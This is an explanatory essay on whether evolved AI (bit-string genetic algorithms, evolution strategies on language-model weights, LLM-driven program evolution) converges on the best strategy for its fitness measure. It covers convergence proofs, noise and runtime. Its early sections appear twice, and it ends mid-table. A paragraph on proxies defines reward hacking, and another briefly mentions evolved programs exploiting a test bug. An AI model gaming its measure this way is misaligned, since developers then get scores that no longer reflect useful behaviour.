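# Whether a large-scale evolved AI would converge on the best strategy for its fitness measure

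## What does it mean for an evolved AI to converge on the best strategy?

An evolutionary algorithm searches for good solutions by imitating natural selection. It makes varied copies of its existing candidates, scores them, and lets the higher-scoring ones leave more descendants. Engineers have used these algorithms since the 1960s, on problems from factory scheduling to robot movement. An evolved AI is a program or neural network produced by such an algorithm. The fitness measure is the score used to select which candidates leave descendants, and a candidate's strategy is how it behaves when the algorithm evaluates it.

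Whether an evolutionary process with enough generations and a large enough population converges on the best strategy depends a good deal on what "converge" and "best" mean, and researchers use both words in several senses.

### One generation by hand

Let the candidates be strings of four bits. The fitness measure counts the ones in a string, with a single exception: 0000 scores 5. There are sixteen possible candidates, and 0000 beats all the others. A run starts with the population 0100 (score 1), 0010 (score 1), 0110 (score 2) and 1101 (score 3). One generation then goes like this:

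1. The algorithm picks two parents, with a bias towards high scores. Say it picks 1101 and 0110.
2. Crossover combines them. Cutting both strings in the middle and swapping the halves gives the children 1110 and 0101.
3. Mutation flips each bit of each child with probability one quarter. Suppose the last bit of 1110 flips, which makes 1111, and 0101 comes through unchanged.
4. Evaluation gives 1111 a score of 4 and 0101 a score of 2.
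5. Selection keeps the best four of the six strings now present: 1111, 1101, 0110 and 0101.

The average score has gone up from 1.75 to 2.75. But the two strings that selection removed, 0100 and 0010, were the only ones a single flip away from 0000.

The fitness landscape explains what went wrong. A landscape gives the fitness of every possible candidate and shows which candidates are neighbours, meaning one mutation apart (here, one flipped bit). A global optimum is a candidate whose fitness no other candidate exceeds, in this case 0000. A local optimum is fitter than all its neighbours but not necessarily the fittest overall. The string 1111 is a local optimum because each of its four neighbours scores 3. To get from 1111 to 0000, the algorithm must either flip all four bits at once, which happens to one child in 256 at this mutation rate, or pass through strings that selection is removing.

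Because parents compete with children for survival, the best string can never drop out, a rule called elitism. Elitism protects progress, but in this landscape it also protects 1111. After a few more generations, the lineage of 1111 (the string and all its descendants) may well fill all four places. Crossover between identical strings yields the same string, so only mutation can still produce anything new. This loss of variety before the population has found the global optimum is called premature convergence.

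Whether 1111 is a local optimum depends on which strings count as its neighbours. Zhou (2025), in *Stagnation in Evolutionary Algorithms*, points out that mathematicians define a neighbourhood by distance alone, while in evolutionary computation it depends in practice on the algorithm's operators. If the algorithm includes a mutation that inverts the whole string, 1111 has a fitter neighbour, 0000, and so is not a local optimum.

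### How people evolve AI today

There are two main ways, and they look rather different from the bit strings.

One is to change the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine its output. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did this to language models of up to 8 billion parameters with an evolution strategy (ES). An ES makes N copies of the model, adds random noise ε to the weights of each copy, and scores every copy on the task. It then moves the original weights θ towards the noise that scored well:

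θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Rₙεₙ

Here Rₙ is the normalised score of copy n and α sets the size of the step. The algorithm merges what it learned from the copies into one updated model, discards them, and draws a new set. With only 30 copies per step, Qiu and colleagues raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5% on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Their best reinforcement learning baseline reached 32.5%.

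Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used large populations instead. Full-size noise for every copy of a large network takes too much memory and time, so they built the noise for each weight matrix from two thin matrices. They trained a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) describes a variant of this method that needs one evaluation per noise direction instead of the two that the released code needs.

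The other way is LLM-driven program evolution, in which a large language model writes new variants of a program and an automatic evaluator scores them. AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this type. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that all the existing systems share. A database holds the programs and their scores, often split into "islands" that evolve separately to preserve variety. The system picks parents from the database, usually favouring high scorers. A language model reads one parent and proposes an edit (mutation), or reads several and combines their ideas (crossover). The evaluator runs and scores the new program, which then goes into the database. The approach needs solutions that can be written as executable programs and a metric that a computer can calculate reliably.

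Developers still train frontier models mainly by gradient methods, which calculate which way to adjust each weight. The question of convergence therefore concerns a possible route to advanced AI as well as tools already in use.

### What "converge" can mean

In the weakest useful sense, a run that records its best candidate so far has converged once that candidate is a global optimum, whatever the current population looks like. Rudolph's *Finite Markov Chain Results in Evolutionary Computation* defines the first hitting time as the first generation whose best fitness equals the global maximum, and says that an algorithm "visits" the optimum if this time is finite with probability one from any starting population.

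A population can find the optimum and then lose it. If a population starts as four copies of the optimum, 0000, and there is no elitism, only the children survive. Each child has a 68% chance of at least one flipped bit, so there is about a 22% chance that all four lose the optimum in the same generation. The population later finds 0000 again, and loses it again. Rudolph therefore reserves "converge" for when the gap between the global maximum and the best fitness in the current population goes to zero (in one of several probabilistic senses).

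*Average Convergence Rate of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2015) calls a population optimal if it includes an optimal solution, so a population of a million candidates would qualify with only one optimal member. A stronger sense of convergence requires the whole population to concentrate on the optimum. Agapie and Wright (2014) study when a mathematical idealisation of one genetic algorithm ends in a population made up of copies of the best candidate. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors, and gives conditions under which fitness concentrates on the maximum *reachable* value. A program is reachable only if a chain of designs from the first program eventually produces it, so the fittest possible program may not be reachable.

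This stronger sense needs adjusting for an ES. If the noise has a fixed size, the copies always stay scattered around the central model, so we can require only that the central model settles on the best strategy.

Finally, people say that a population has converged when it has merely stopped changing, which can happen whatever its fitness. In a simple example from Zhou, two candidates each move a fixed fraction of the way towards the other at every step. If they start at 0 and 10 and the fraction is one quarter, they move to 2.5 and 7.5, then to 3.75 and 6.25, and end up together at 5. The rule doesn't use the fitness function at all. Zhou also notes that a best-so-far score must level off somewhere if it can only improve and has a limit. In the bit-string example, it could stay at 4 for a long time.

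Zhou's experiments are less convincing than the argument. Zhou ran six standard algorithms on three specially built functions until their best result had stalled for up to 1,000 generations. They mostly stopped at points where the slope was still steep, so those points were not exact minima. But the functions have such fine ripples that the slope can be steep very close to a minimum, so the steepness is little indication of how far off the algorithms were.

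Programs mutated by a language model can converge even without selection. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a language model mutate small programs for a grid-world agent in chains of 300 successive mutations. They accepted every valid result, so fitness could not cause convergence. In 87% of the chains, over 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Conventional random mutation showed nothing comparable. The programming language in the experiment was tiny, and a richer one might leave more room for novelty. Still, if a population of LLM-written programs stops producing new ideas, one should suspect the language model's tendency to repeat itself before concluding that there is nothing better to find.

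### What "best" can mean

Suppose a team evolves controllers for a walking delivery robot, and the fitness measure is the distance covered in one simulated trial over bumpy ground. The search produces three controllers. The first lunges, with an even chance of staying upright and covering 10 metres or falling and covering only 2, and in its trial it happened to stay upright. The second shuffles and reliably covers 7 metres, but shakes most of its parcels loose. The third walks carefully, covers 5 metres and keeps hold of the parcel.

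| Controller | Score in its one trial | Average over many trials | Parcels delivered out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunging | 10 m | 6 m | 0 |
| Shuffling | 7 m | 7 m | 2 |
| Careful | 5 m | 5 m | 10 |

The lunging controller has the highest measured score, the shuffling one has the highest expected score, and the careful one is the most useful to the designers.

Noise causes the gap between a candidate's measured and expected scores. Theorists define the optimum by the true fitness function, even when the algorithm has access only to noisy scores, as in *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (2018). The effect of a lucky score depends on whether the algorithm reuses it. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) distinguishes evaluating a candidate once and reusing that score from evaluating it again whenever the algorithm needs the score.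 If an algorithm with elitism reuses scores, the lunging controller keeps its score of 10 metres and stays on top until another candidate scores higher.

*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) reports that simple algorithms handle noise better without re-evaluation. When a candidate gets in on an inflated score, another that truly deserves the score is usually close by, and the algorithm can find it. Re-evaluation adds a second kind of error, because a good parent may get an unlucky score and lose its place to a worse child. I would not extend this result to the robot, because no controller in the example truly averages 10 metres, so the algorithm cannot find one nearby that deserves the score.

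## What does it mean for an evolved AI to converge on the best strategy?

An evolutionary algorithm searches for good solutions by imitating natural selection. It makes varied copies of its current candidates, scores them, and lets the higher-scoring ones leave more descendants. An evolved AI is a program or neural network produced this way. The fitness measure is the score used to select which candidates leave descendants, and a candidate's strategy is its behaviour during evaluation.

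Whether an evolved AI converges on the best strategy, given enough generations and a large enough population, depends a good deal on what "converge" and "best" mean. Researchers use both words in several senses.

### One generation by hand

Let the candidates be strings of four bits. The fitness measure counts the ones in a string, with a single exception: 0000 scores 5. There are sixteen possible candidates, and 0000 beats all the others. A run starts with the population 0100 (score 1), 0010 (score 1), 0110 (score 2) and 1101 (score 3). One generation then goes like this:

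1. The algorithm picks two parents, with a bias towards high scores. Say it picks 1101 and 0110.
2. Crossover combines them. Cutting both strings in the middle and swapping the halves gives the children 1110 and 0101.
3. Mutation flips each bit of each child with probability one quarter. Suppose the last bit of 1110 flips, which makes 1111, and 0101 comes through unchanged.
4. Evaluation gives 1111 a score of 4 and 0101 a score of 2.
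5. Selection keeps the best four of the six strings now present: 1111, 1101, 0110 and 0101.

The average score rose from 1.75 to 2.75. But the two strings that selection removed, 0100 and 0010, were the only ones in the population a single flip away from 0000.

We can see what went wrong by looking at the fitness landscape, which consists of the fitness of every possible candidate and a record of which candidates are one mutation apart (here, one flipped bit). A global optimum is a candidate whose fitness no other possible candidate exceeds, which here is 0000. A local optimum is fitter than every candidate one mutation away, but not necessarily the fittest overall. The string 1111 is a local optimum because its four neighbours each have a lower score of 3. To get from 1111 to 0000, the algorithm must either flip all four bits at once, which happens to one child in 256 at this mutation rate,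 or pass through lower-scoring strings that selection tends to remove.

Because parents compete with children for survival in step 5, the best string can never drop out. This rule, called elitism, protects progress, but in this landscape it also protects 1111. After a few more generations, copies of 1111 may well fill all four places, all of them in the lineage of 1101 (that is, 1101 and all its descendants). Crossover between identical strings yields the same string, so only mutation can still produce anything new. This loss of variety before the population has found the global optimum is called premature convergence.

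Whether 1111 is a local optimum depends on which strings count as its neighbours. Zhou (2025) points out in *Stagnation in Evolutionary Algorithms* that mathematicians define a neighbourhood without reference to any algorithm, while in evolutionary computation it depends in practice on the algorithm's operators. If the algorithm also has a mutation that inverts the whole string, 1111 has a fitter neighbour, 0000, and is no longer a local optimum.

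### How people evolve AI today

There are two main ways, and both look rather different from the bit strings.

One is to change the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine its output. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did this to language models of up to 8 billion parameters with an evolution strategy (ES). An ES makes N copies of the model, adds random noise ε to the weights of each copy, and scores every copy on the task. It then moves the original weights θ towards the noise that scored well:

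θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Rₙεₙ

Here Rₙ is the normalised score of copy n, and α sets the size of the step. The algorithm merges all the copies into one updated model and then draws a fresh set, so no copy is carried over to the next step. With only 30 copies per step, Qiu and colleagues raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5% on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Their best reinforcement learning baseline reached 32.5%.

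Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used large populations instead. Full-size noise for every copy of a large network takes too much memory and time, so they built the noise for each weight matrix from two thin matrices, and trained a language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) describes a variant of the method that needs one evaluation per noise direction, while the released code needs two.

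The other way is LLM-driven program evolution, in which a large language model writes new variants of a program and an automatic evaluator scores them, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He et al., 2026) describes a loop that existing systems share. A database holds the programs with their scores, often split into "islands" that evolve separately to preserve variety. The system picks parents from the database, usually favouring high scorers. A language model then proposes an edit to one parent (mutation) or combines ideas from several (crossover). The evaluator runs the new program, which goes into the database with its score. The method requires solutions that are executable programs and a reliable metric that a computer can calculate.

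Developers still train frontier models mainly by gradient methods, which calculate the direction to move each weight. The question of convergence therefore concerns a possible route to advanced AI as well as tools already in use.

### What "converge" can mean

In the weakest useful sense, a run has converged once the best candidate it has recorded is a global optimum, whatever the current population looks like. In *Finite Markov Chain Results in Evolutionary Computation*, Rudolph defines a first hitting time as the first generation whose best fitness equals the global maximum. An algorithm "visits" the optimum if this time is finite with probability one from any starting population.

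A population can find the best strategy and then lose it. Suppose a population has four copies of the optimum, 0000, and no elitism, so that only children survive. Each child has a 68% chance of at least one flipped bit, so there is about a 22% chance that the next generation has no copy of 0000. The population later finds 0000 again, and loses it again. Rudolph therefore says an algorithm converges only if the gap between the global maximum and the best fitness in the current population goes to zero (in one of several probabilistic senses).

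Even that is a modest requirement. *Average Convergence Rate of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2015) calls a population optimal if it includes an optimal solution, so a million candidates with one optimal member would qualify. A stronger sense of convergence requires the whole population to concentrate on the optimum. Agapie and Wright (2014) study when an idealised model of one genetic algorithm ends in a population of copies of the best candidate. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors, and gives conditions under which fitness concentrates on the maximum reachable value. A program is reachable only if some chain of designs leads to it from the first program, so the fittest possible program may not be reachable.

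This stronger sense of convergence needs adjusting for an evolution strategy (ES). If the noise has a fixed size, the copies stay scattered around the central model forever, so we can require only that the central model settles on the best strategy.

Finally, people say that a population has converged when it has stopped changing, which need not have anything to do with fitness. In Zhou's example, two candidates each move a fixed fraction of the way towards the other at every step. If they start at 0 and 10 and the fraction is one quarter, they move to 2.5 and 7.5, then to 3.75 and 6.25, and both approach 5. The rule doesn't use the fitness function. Zhou also notes that a best-so-far score must level off somewhere if it can only improve and has a limit. In the bit-string example, it could stay at 4 for a long time.

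Zhou's experiments are less convincing than his argument. He ran six existing algorithms on three specially built functions until their best result had stalled for up to 1,000 generations. On average, they mostly stopped where the slope was still steep, so not at exact minima. But the functions have such fine ripples that the slope can be steep very close to a minimum, so steepness is a poor guide to how far off the algorithms were.

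When a population of LLM-written programs stops producing new ideas, the cause may be the language model's bias, which would look much the same from outside as having found the optimum. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a language model mutate small programs for a grid-world agent in chains of 300 successive mutations. They accepted every valid result, so selection for fitness could not make the programs settle down. Even so, in 87% of the chains, over 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Conventional random mutation showed nothing comparable. The experiment used a tiny programming language, and a richer one might leave more room for novelty.

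### What "best" can mean

Suppose a team evolves controllers for a walking delivery robot, and the fitness measure is the distance covered in one simulated trial over bumpy ground. Evolution produces three controllers. The first lunges, and is equally likely to stay upright and cover 10 metres or to fall and cover 2. In its trial, it stayed upright. The second shuffles and reliably covers 7 metres, but shakes most of its parcels loose. The third walks carefully, covers 5 metres and keeps hold of its parcels.

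| Controller | Score in its one trial | Average over many trials | Parcels delivered out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunging | 10 m | 6 m | 0 |
| Shuffling | 7 m | 7 m | 2 |
| Careful | 5 m | 5 m | 10 |

The lunging controller has the highest measured score, the shuffling one has the highest expected score, and the careful one is the most useful to the designers.

Noise causes the gap between measured and expected score. In *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (2018), the algorithm has access only to noisy scores but should find the optimum of the true fitness function. The effect of a lucky score depends on whether the algorithm reuses it. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) distinguishes evaluating a candidate once and reusing that score from re-evaluating it whenever the algorithm needs its score. With a single evaluation and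 elitism, the lunging controller keeps its 10-metre score and stays ranked first until another candidate scores higher.

*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) reports that simple search algorithms handle noise better without re-evaluation. If a candidate is accepted because its score was wrongly high, the algorithm can recover by finding a nearby candidate that truly has that score. Re-evaluation adds a second kind of error, because a good parent may get an unlucky score and be replaced by a worse child. In the robot example, however, no controller truly averages 10 metres, so the algorithm can't correct the mistake by finding a nearby one that does.

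An ES uses a different kind of average. Sarkar and colleagues explain that it maximises the expected fitness of the noisy copies around the central model, not the fitness of any one set of weights. The best solution can differ between these two measures even when every score is exact. In the bit-string landscape, mutated copies of 0000 score 2.58 on average and mutated copies of 1111 score 3.02, so by this standard the local optimum, 1111, is better.

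More trials would expose the lunging controller but would never promote the careful one, because the fitness measure counts distance and not parcels. Distance is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome the designers want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a candidate scores well by means that do not serve the measure's purpose. Harris therefore treats an AI system's fitness and its utility to humans as separate quantities, which may or may not go together.

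### The claim to test

A claim about measured scores would be too easy to satisfy, since a lucky trial would do. A claim about usefulness would mix up two questions: whether evolution finds the top of its fitness measure, and whether the top is a good place to be. Expected score, averaged over the noise in evaluation, is the sensible standard for the first question. It also seems fair to start from the least demanding sense of "converge" that still has something to do with fitness, and to let the population around the best candidate do what it likes. The claim is then:

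An evolutionary process converges on the best strategy for a fixed fitness measure if the probability that the top-ranked candidate it has kept is a global optimum approaches one as the number of generations and the population size grow. A candidate is a global optimum if no other possible candidate has a higher expected score.

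## When is the best strategy certain to be found eventually?

Many evolutionary algorithms are certain to find the best strategy eventually, and the proof takes only a few lines. It treats the algorithm as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. Here the state is the whole population, so the current population determines the probabilities for the next one. In the four-bit example there are 16⁴ = 65,536 possible populations.

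### The basic proof

Suppose that every generation has a probability of at least p of producing a global optimum, whatever population it starts from.

1. The chance that the first generation misses is at most 1 − p.
2. If it misses, the second generation starts from some other population without the optimum. Its chance of missing is again at most 1 − p, so the chance of two misses in a row is at most (1 − p)².
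3. After t generations, the chance of having missed every time is at most (1 − p)ᵗ, which tends to zero as t grows.
4. Once the optimum appears, elitism keeps it, because no other candidate can beat it.

In the four-bit example, the hardest starting point is 1111, from which one child in 256 becomes 0000. With two children per generation, p is about 0.78%. The chance that the algorithm has not found 0000 is at most 46% after 100 generations and 0.04% after 1,000, and it approaches zero as the number of generations grows.

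Rudolph proves the same result for algorithms that may need a chain of up to k mutations to reach the optimum, with a bound that shrinks once every k generations. But then selection must give every candidate some minimum chance of surviving, because the intermediate steps may score badly. The four-bit algorithm always keeps the best four strings. If its mutation could flip only one bit at a time, a population of four copies of 1111 would be permanently stuck, since every new string would score 3 and selection would remove it.

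In *A Unified Markov Chain Approach to Analysing Randomised Search Heuristics*, He, He and Yao (2018) consider algorithms that record their best candidate and search a finite space by fixed rules. They show that such an algorithm converges if and only if it can get from every non-optimal state to a better one in finitely many steps. They illustrate failure with the function (x − 49)² on the whole numbers from 0 to 100, which has a local maximum at 0 and its global maximum at 100. A search that starts at 20, moves one step at a time and accepts only improvements can only move towards 0. Its average fitness over 100,000 runs levelled off after about 5,000 iterations, so it looked on a plot as if it had converged, but no run had reached 100. If the search accepts a worse position half the time, it can always cross the dip, so it converges.

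### Keeping the best candidate

The canonical genetic algorithm uses mutation, crossover and selection in proportion to fitness, but no elitism. Rudolph's *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (1994) proved that it never converges to the global optimum, whatever its starting population and crossover method. Mutation can turn any population into any other in a single generation, so in the long run every possible population has a positive probability of occurring, including those without the optimum. The probability that the current population contains the optimum therefore settles at a value below one.

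Rudolph fixed this by adding one extra slot that holds a copy of the best candidate so far and takes no part in breeding. The algorithm updates the slot only when it finds a better candidate. With this change the algorithm converges, which Rudolph attributes to the "algorithmic trick" of keeping a record and not to anything in the genetic algorithm itself.

Other fixes are harder to get right. Lowering the mutation rate over time fails, according to Rudolph, because the chance of finding the optimum falls at the same rate as the chance of losing it, so the algorithm either stops finding it or goes on losing it. *Linear analysis of genetic algorithms* shows that, for a large class of fitness rescalings, exaggerating fitness differences doesn't lead to a population of only optimal members while the mutation rate stays above some positive minimum. A fixed mutation rate can work if selection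 becomes stricter over time. Some algorithms without elitism do converge, and Rudolph's *Convergence of Non-Elitist Strategies* gives sufficient conditions.

This requirement is easy to meet for evolved AI. A program database only has to keep its top entry, and the operators of an evolution strategy can save the best set of weights to disk.

### Neural network weights

Neural network weights vary continuously, or nearly so, and random noise has zero chance of landing exactly on one particular setting. *Average Convergence Rate of Evolutionary Algorithms II* (Chen and He, 2018) points out that the time to reach the exact optimum of a continuous problem is normally infinite. Theorists therefore ask whether the search gets within some small distance ε of the best score.

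Even this can fail if the optimum is isolated. Solis and Wets (1981), in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, give the example of minimising x², altered at the single point x = 1 so that the value there is −10. A random search will approach 0 and never learn of the −10. They therefore replace the true minimum with the lowest level that a region of positive volume comes close to, which in this example is 0. They prove that a search gets within ε of that level, with probability tending to one, under two conditions:

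- The search never moves to a worse point, and never passes over a sample that is better than its current point.
- For every region A of positive volume, the chance of missing A forever is zero. In symbols, (1 − μ₀(A)) · (1 − μ₁(A)) · (1 − μ₂(A)) · … = 0, where μₖ(A) is the probability that the sample at step k falls in A.

Rudolph's *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* uses a stricter sampling requirement, that the chance of hitting the near-optimal region stay above a fixed δ > 0 at every step. The chance of having missed the region after t steps is then at most (1 − δ)ᵗ. Solis and Wets allow the chance of a hit to shrink if it does so slowly enough. Chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, because the probability of having missed after t steps is 1/(t + 1), which goes to zero. With chances of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of all runs never hit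 the region.

Practical evolution strategies often adjust their own step size, which can remove the guarantee of eventually finding the best strategy. In *Self-Adaptation and Global Convergence*, Rudolph analyses a search that enlarges its steps after a success and shrinks them after a failure. He starts it at the bottom of the shallower of two valleys, where only a jump into the deeper valley counts as a success. Each failed jump makes the next one less likely, and the chances fall so fast that the search may never cross, even though the function is continuous. This remains true with heavier-tailed noise or several offspring at a time. A positive lower limit on the step size restores the guarantee, as long as the region of points at least as good as the starting point is bounded.

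Many neural networks don't meet that last requirement. In a network with the common ReLU activation, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the output unchanged. Repeating this gives equally good settings with arbitrarily large weights. A search could therefore keep moving further from any given optimum, so the proof no longer gives a fixed δ.

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *A New Scope and Domain Measure Comparison Method for Global Convergence*, argue that, in general, an algorithm whose members are all sure to settle down can't be sure to find the global optimum, because the region it searches becomes too small. They also warn that published convergence proofs can be wrong. Some analyses of the "grey wolf" algorithm, for instance, treat a parameter that changes over time as fixed, and so apply Rudolph's theorem to a process it doesn't cover. The term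 "global convergence" can also be misleading. Glasmachers (2017), in *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy*, proves it in the sense that the search approaches a critical point (roughly, a place where the landscape is locally flat) from any starting position, but this point need not be the global optimum.

### How the conditions fail for an evolved AI

Apart from keeping the best candidate, the proofs need four things:

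1. a fitness measure that stays fixed
2. exact evaluation
3. a best candidate that exists
4. variation that can reach it from anywhere, with a chance that doesn't fade away too fast

The proof that the best strategy will eventually be found assumes a fixed fitness measure. Suppose a team is evolving programs against a set of tests, notices that some programs exploit a bug in the tests, and fixes it. The stored champion still has its score from the old tests. If the team re-scores every program it has kept, the guarantee applies again, but only to the search from that point on. If the measure never stops changing, the proof never applies. This can happen even if nobody changes the evaluator, because fitness may depend on opponents that are also evolving.

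**Exact evaluation.** When scores are noisy, elitism can keep the best strategy out of the population. Suppose evolution produces a robot controller that reliably covers 9 metres, the most any controller can reliably cover. The algorithm compares it with the lunging controller's one lucky score of 10 and rejects it. This would happen even if evolution produced the same controller a thousand times, so the proof fails at the step that requires the algorithm to keep the optimum. If the algorithm instead runs a new trial for each comparison, the lunging controller wins half the time, and the population goes back to finding the optimum and losing it.

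Averaging over ten trials makes the error much rarer. The lunging controller then needs to stay upright at least nine times to beat 9 metres, which has a probability of about 1.1%. But a search that runs forever will still make this error repeatedly. To restore the guarantee, the number of trials per candidate has to keep growing. If there are finitely many candidates and the algorithm keeps adding trials for each one, every average tends to the true expected score and the best candidate eventually has the highest average, but this takes a great deal of computation.

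**A best candidate must exist.** If programs can be any length, there may not be one. Suppose the score is the number of correct digits of π that a program prints before it stops. For every program, there is another that prints one more digit, so fitness can rise forever. Even if a best program does exist, the population may drift towards longer and longer programs, which are less and less likely to mutate back into the best one. The successive chances of finding it could shrink like 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and the search might never find it. A cap on program length solves both problems because it leaves only finitely many programs. In practice, limits on memory and running time have much the same effect.

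Variation must be able to reach the best strategy, which is difficult when a language model writes the variants, because it makes some programs far more likely than others. A language model produces a program one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the best program contains just twenty tokens to which the model gives a chance of one in a million each, its probability is at most 10⁻¹²⁰ per attempt. That is above zero, so the theorem still holds, but it is zero for practical purposes. The probability can also be exactly zero, because many systems sample only from the more likely tokens. Solis and Wets rule out any search that consistently ignores part of the space, and the repetitive mutation chains that Gurkan and colleagues observed suggest that a language model may come close to doing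 this. Self-designing AIs could have the same problem, because the existing programs choose the variants and may never choose to build some of the possible programs.

The guarantee is easy to restore in full. Once in every thousand attempts, the system could draw a program completely at random from all those below the length cap, without using the language model. Every program below the cap would then have a fixed positive chance of being drawn.

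### Why the guarantee is weak

With that repair, the random draws alone would supply the guarantee, even if the language model contributed nothing. Random sampling that keeps its best result satisfies both of Solis and Wets's conditions without inheritance or selection of parents. In the four-bit example, when evolution is stuck at 1111, a random string is more likely to be 0000 (probability 1/16) than a mutated copy of 1111 is (probability 1/256).

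Rudolph discusses an algorithm that Evans designed to guarantee eventually finding the best string without mutation. It permanently keeps one random string and its exact opposite, and sometimes crosses the two by taking each bit from either parent with equal probability. Since the parents differ in every bit, the child is equally likely to be any string. Rudolph calls this a disguised form of mutation.

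A proof of convergence is no evidence that selection helps the search. Rudolph wrote in 1994 that convergence should be the minimum requirement for an evolutionary algorithm, but that knowing it is of no practical interest, because one can search a finite space by listing every candidate. For strings of 1,000 bits, the list has about 10³⁰¹ entries. The theorem still guarantees success in finite time, but that time could be longer than the age of the universe. More recent theory often takes convergence for granted. *Estimation of Hitting Time by Hitting Probability for Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* (He, Chong and Yao, 2025), for example, assumes it at the outset and studies the expected time.

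Features that make a search fast can even remove the guarantee that it will eventually find the best strategy. On a simple bowl-shaped function, Chen and He compared fixed steps with steps that shrink near the optimum. Over about 400 generations, the fixed version reduced its error by an average of 4% per generation, and the adaptive version by 51%. The comparison overstates the benefit of adaptation, because the step size was set to the distance from the optimum, which a real search doesn't know. But the direction of the result agrees with Rudolph's view that self-adapting steps may leave the search in the wrong valley but take it to the bottom of whichever valley it is in very quickly. He thinks several fast runs from different starting points may well be good enough in practice.

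The guarantee also doesn't include a rule for when to stop. If each sample has a known chance m of hitting the target, ln(0.01)/ln(1 − m) samples are enough for 99% confidence, which for random four-bit strings means 72 draws. But as Solis and Wets note, people who need random search seldom know m. They also report Dixon's argument that, even for a smooth function, any finite number of samples leaves an unsampled region where the function could be changed to contain the global minimum without changing any score seen so far. An evolved AI could therefore already be using the best possible strategy, and its developers couldn't tell from the scores unless the measure had a known maximum, such as passing every test in a suite.

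## How many generations can it take?

The guarantee that evolution eventually finds the best strategy puts no limit on how long that takes. Runtime analysis is the branch of theory that tries to supply such a limit, by counting the fitness evaluations an algorithm needs before it first produces a global optimum. Much of this work uses the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a single parent, a string of n bits. In each generation, the algorithm copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and keeps the better of parent and child (the child, if they tie). For strings of 100 bits, it can need about a thousand evaluations or about 10²⁰⁰, depending on the fitness measure.

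### Three landscapes

Suppose first that fitness is the number of ones in the string, a problem theorists call OneMax. If i bits are still wrong, the child is better whenever mutation flips one of those bits and leaves the other 99 alone. For any particular wrong bit, this has probability (1/100) × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 1/(100e), where e ≈ 2.718. Any of the i wrong bits will do, so the expected wait is at most about 272/i evaluations. A random starting string has about 50 wrong bits, so the first improvement takes about 5 evaluations, and the last takes about 272. The waits from i = 50 down to i = 1 add up to about 1,220 evaluations, close to the roughly 1,250 given by the standard formula e·n·ln n.

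*Drift Analysis with Fitness Levels for Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* (He and Zhou, 2023) describes the general method, which is to sort the candidates into levels by fitness and add up the expected time to leave each level. This sum can be too high because a run may skip some levels, so He and colleagues weight the time spent at each level by the probability that the run ever visits it.

Blind sampling would need about 2¹⁰⁰ (1.3 × 10³⁰) draws to find the same string. The (1+1) algorithm is much faster because OneMax rewards partial success. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) makes the same comparison for sequences of L letters from an alphabet of size b. Blind search takes bᴸ steps on average. If selection can lock in one correct letter at a time, even a population of one finds the sequence in time proportional to L when the letters must come in a fixed order, and roughly proportional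 to ln L when they can come in any order.

A change to the fitness measure can put a gap in front of the optimum. Strings with up to 90 ones still score higher the more ones they have, and the string of 100 ones still scores highest, but strings with 91 to 99 ones score worse than all the others. The algorithm quickly climbs to 90 ones and then rejects every child that goes only part of the way across the gap. To reach the optimum, it has to flip all ten remaining zeros at once and leave the 90 ones unchanged, which has probability (1/100)¹⁰ × 0.99⁹⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²¹. The expected wait is therefore about 2.5 × 10²⁰ evaluations, or about 7,800 years at a billion evaluations per second. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) gives the general formula for the chance of crossing a gap of k bits, n⁻ᵏ(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

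The third landscape is the earlier four-bit example enlarged to 100 bits. Fitness counts the ones, except that the string of 100 zeros scores 101. Almost every run climbs to all ones and gets stuck there. Escaping requires flipping all 100 bits at once, which has probability (1/100)¹⁰⁰, so the expected wait is 10²⁰⁰ evaluations. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) proves a lower bound of this kind for gaps of every width. A gap as wide as the whole string gives the same trap with ones and zeros swapped.

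Random sampling needs 1.3 × 10³⁰ draws on this landscape, so evolution is worse than random sampling by a factor of about 10¹⁷⁰. This is because evolution keeps no record of what it has tried and spends nearly all its time re-testing strings close to all ones.

### What parallel evaluation buys

A developer with a lot of hardware can evaluate many offspring of the same parent at once. This divides the number of generations by the number of offspring, at best. For the 100-bit gap landscape, the expected waits at the edge of the gap are:

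| Width of gap | Evaluations | Generations with a billion offspring each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 27,000 | 1 |
| 5 bits | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 26 |
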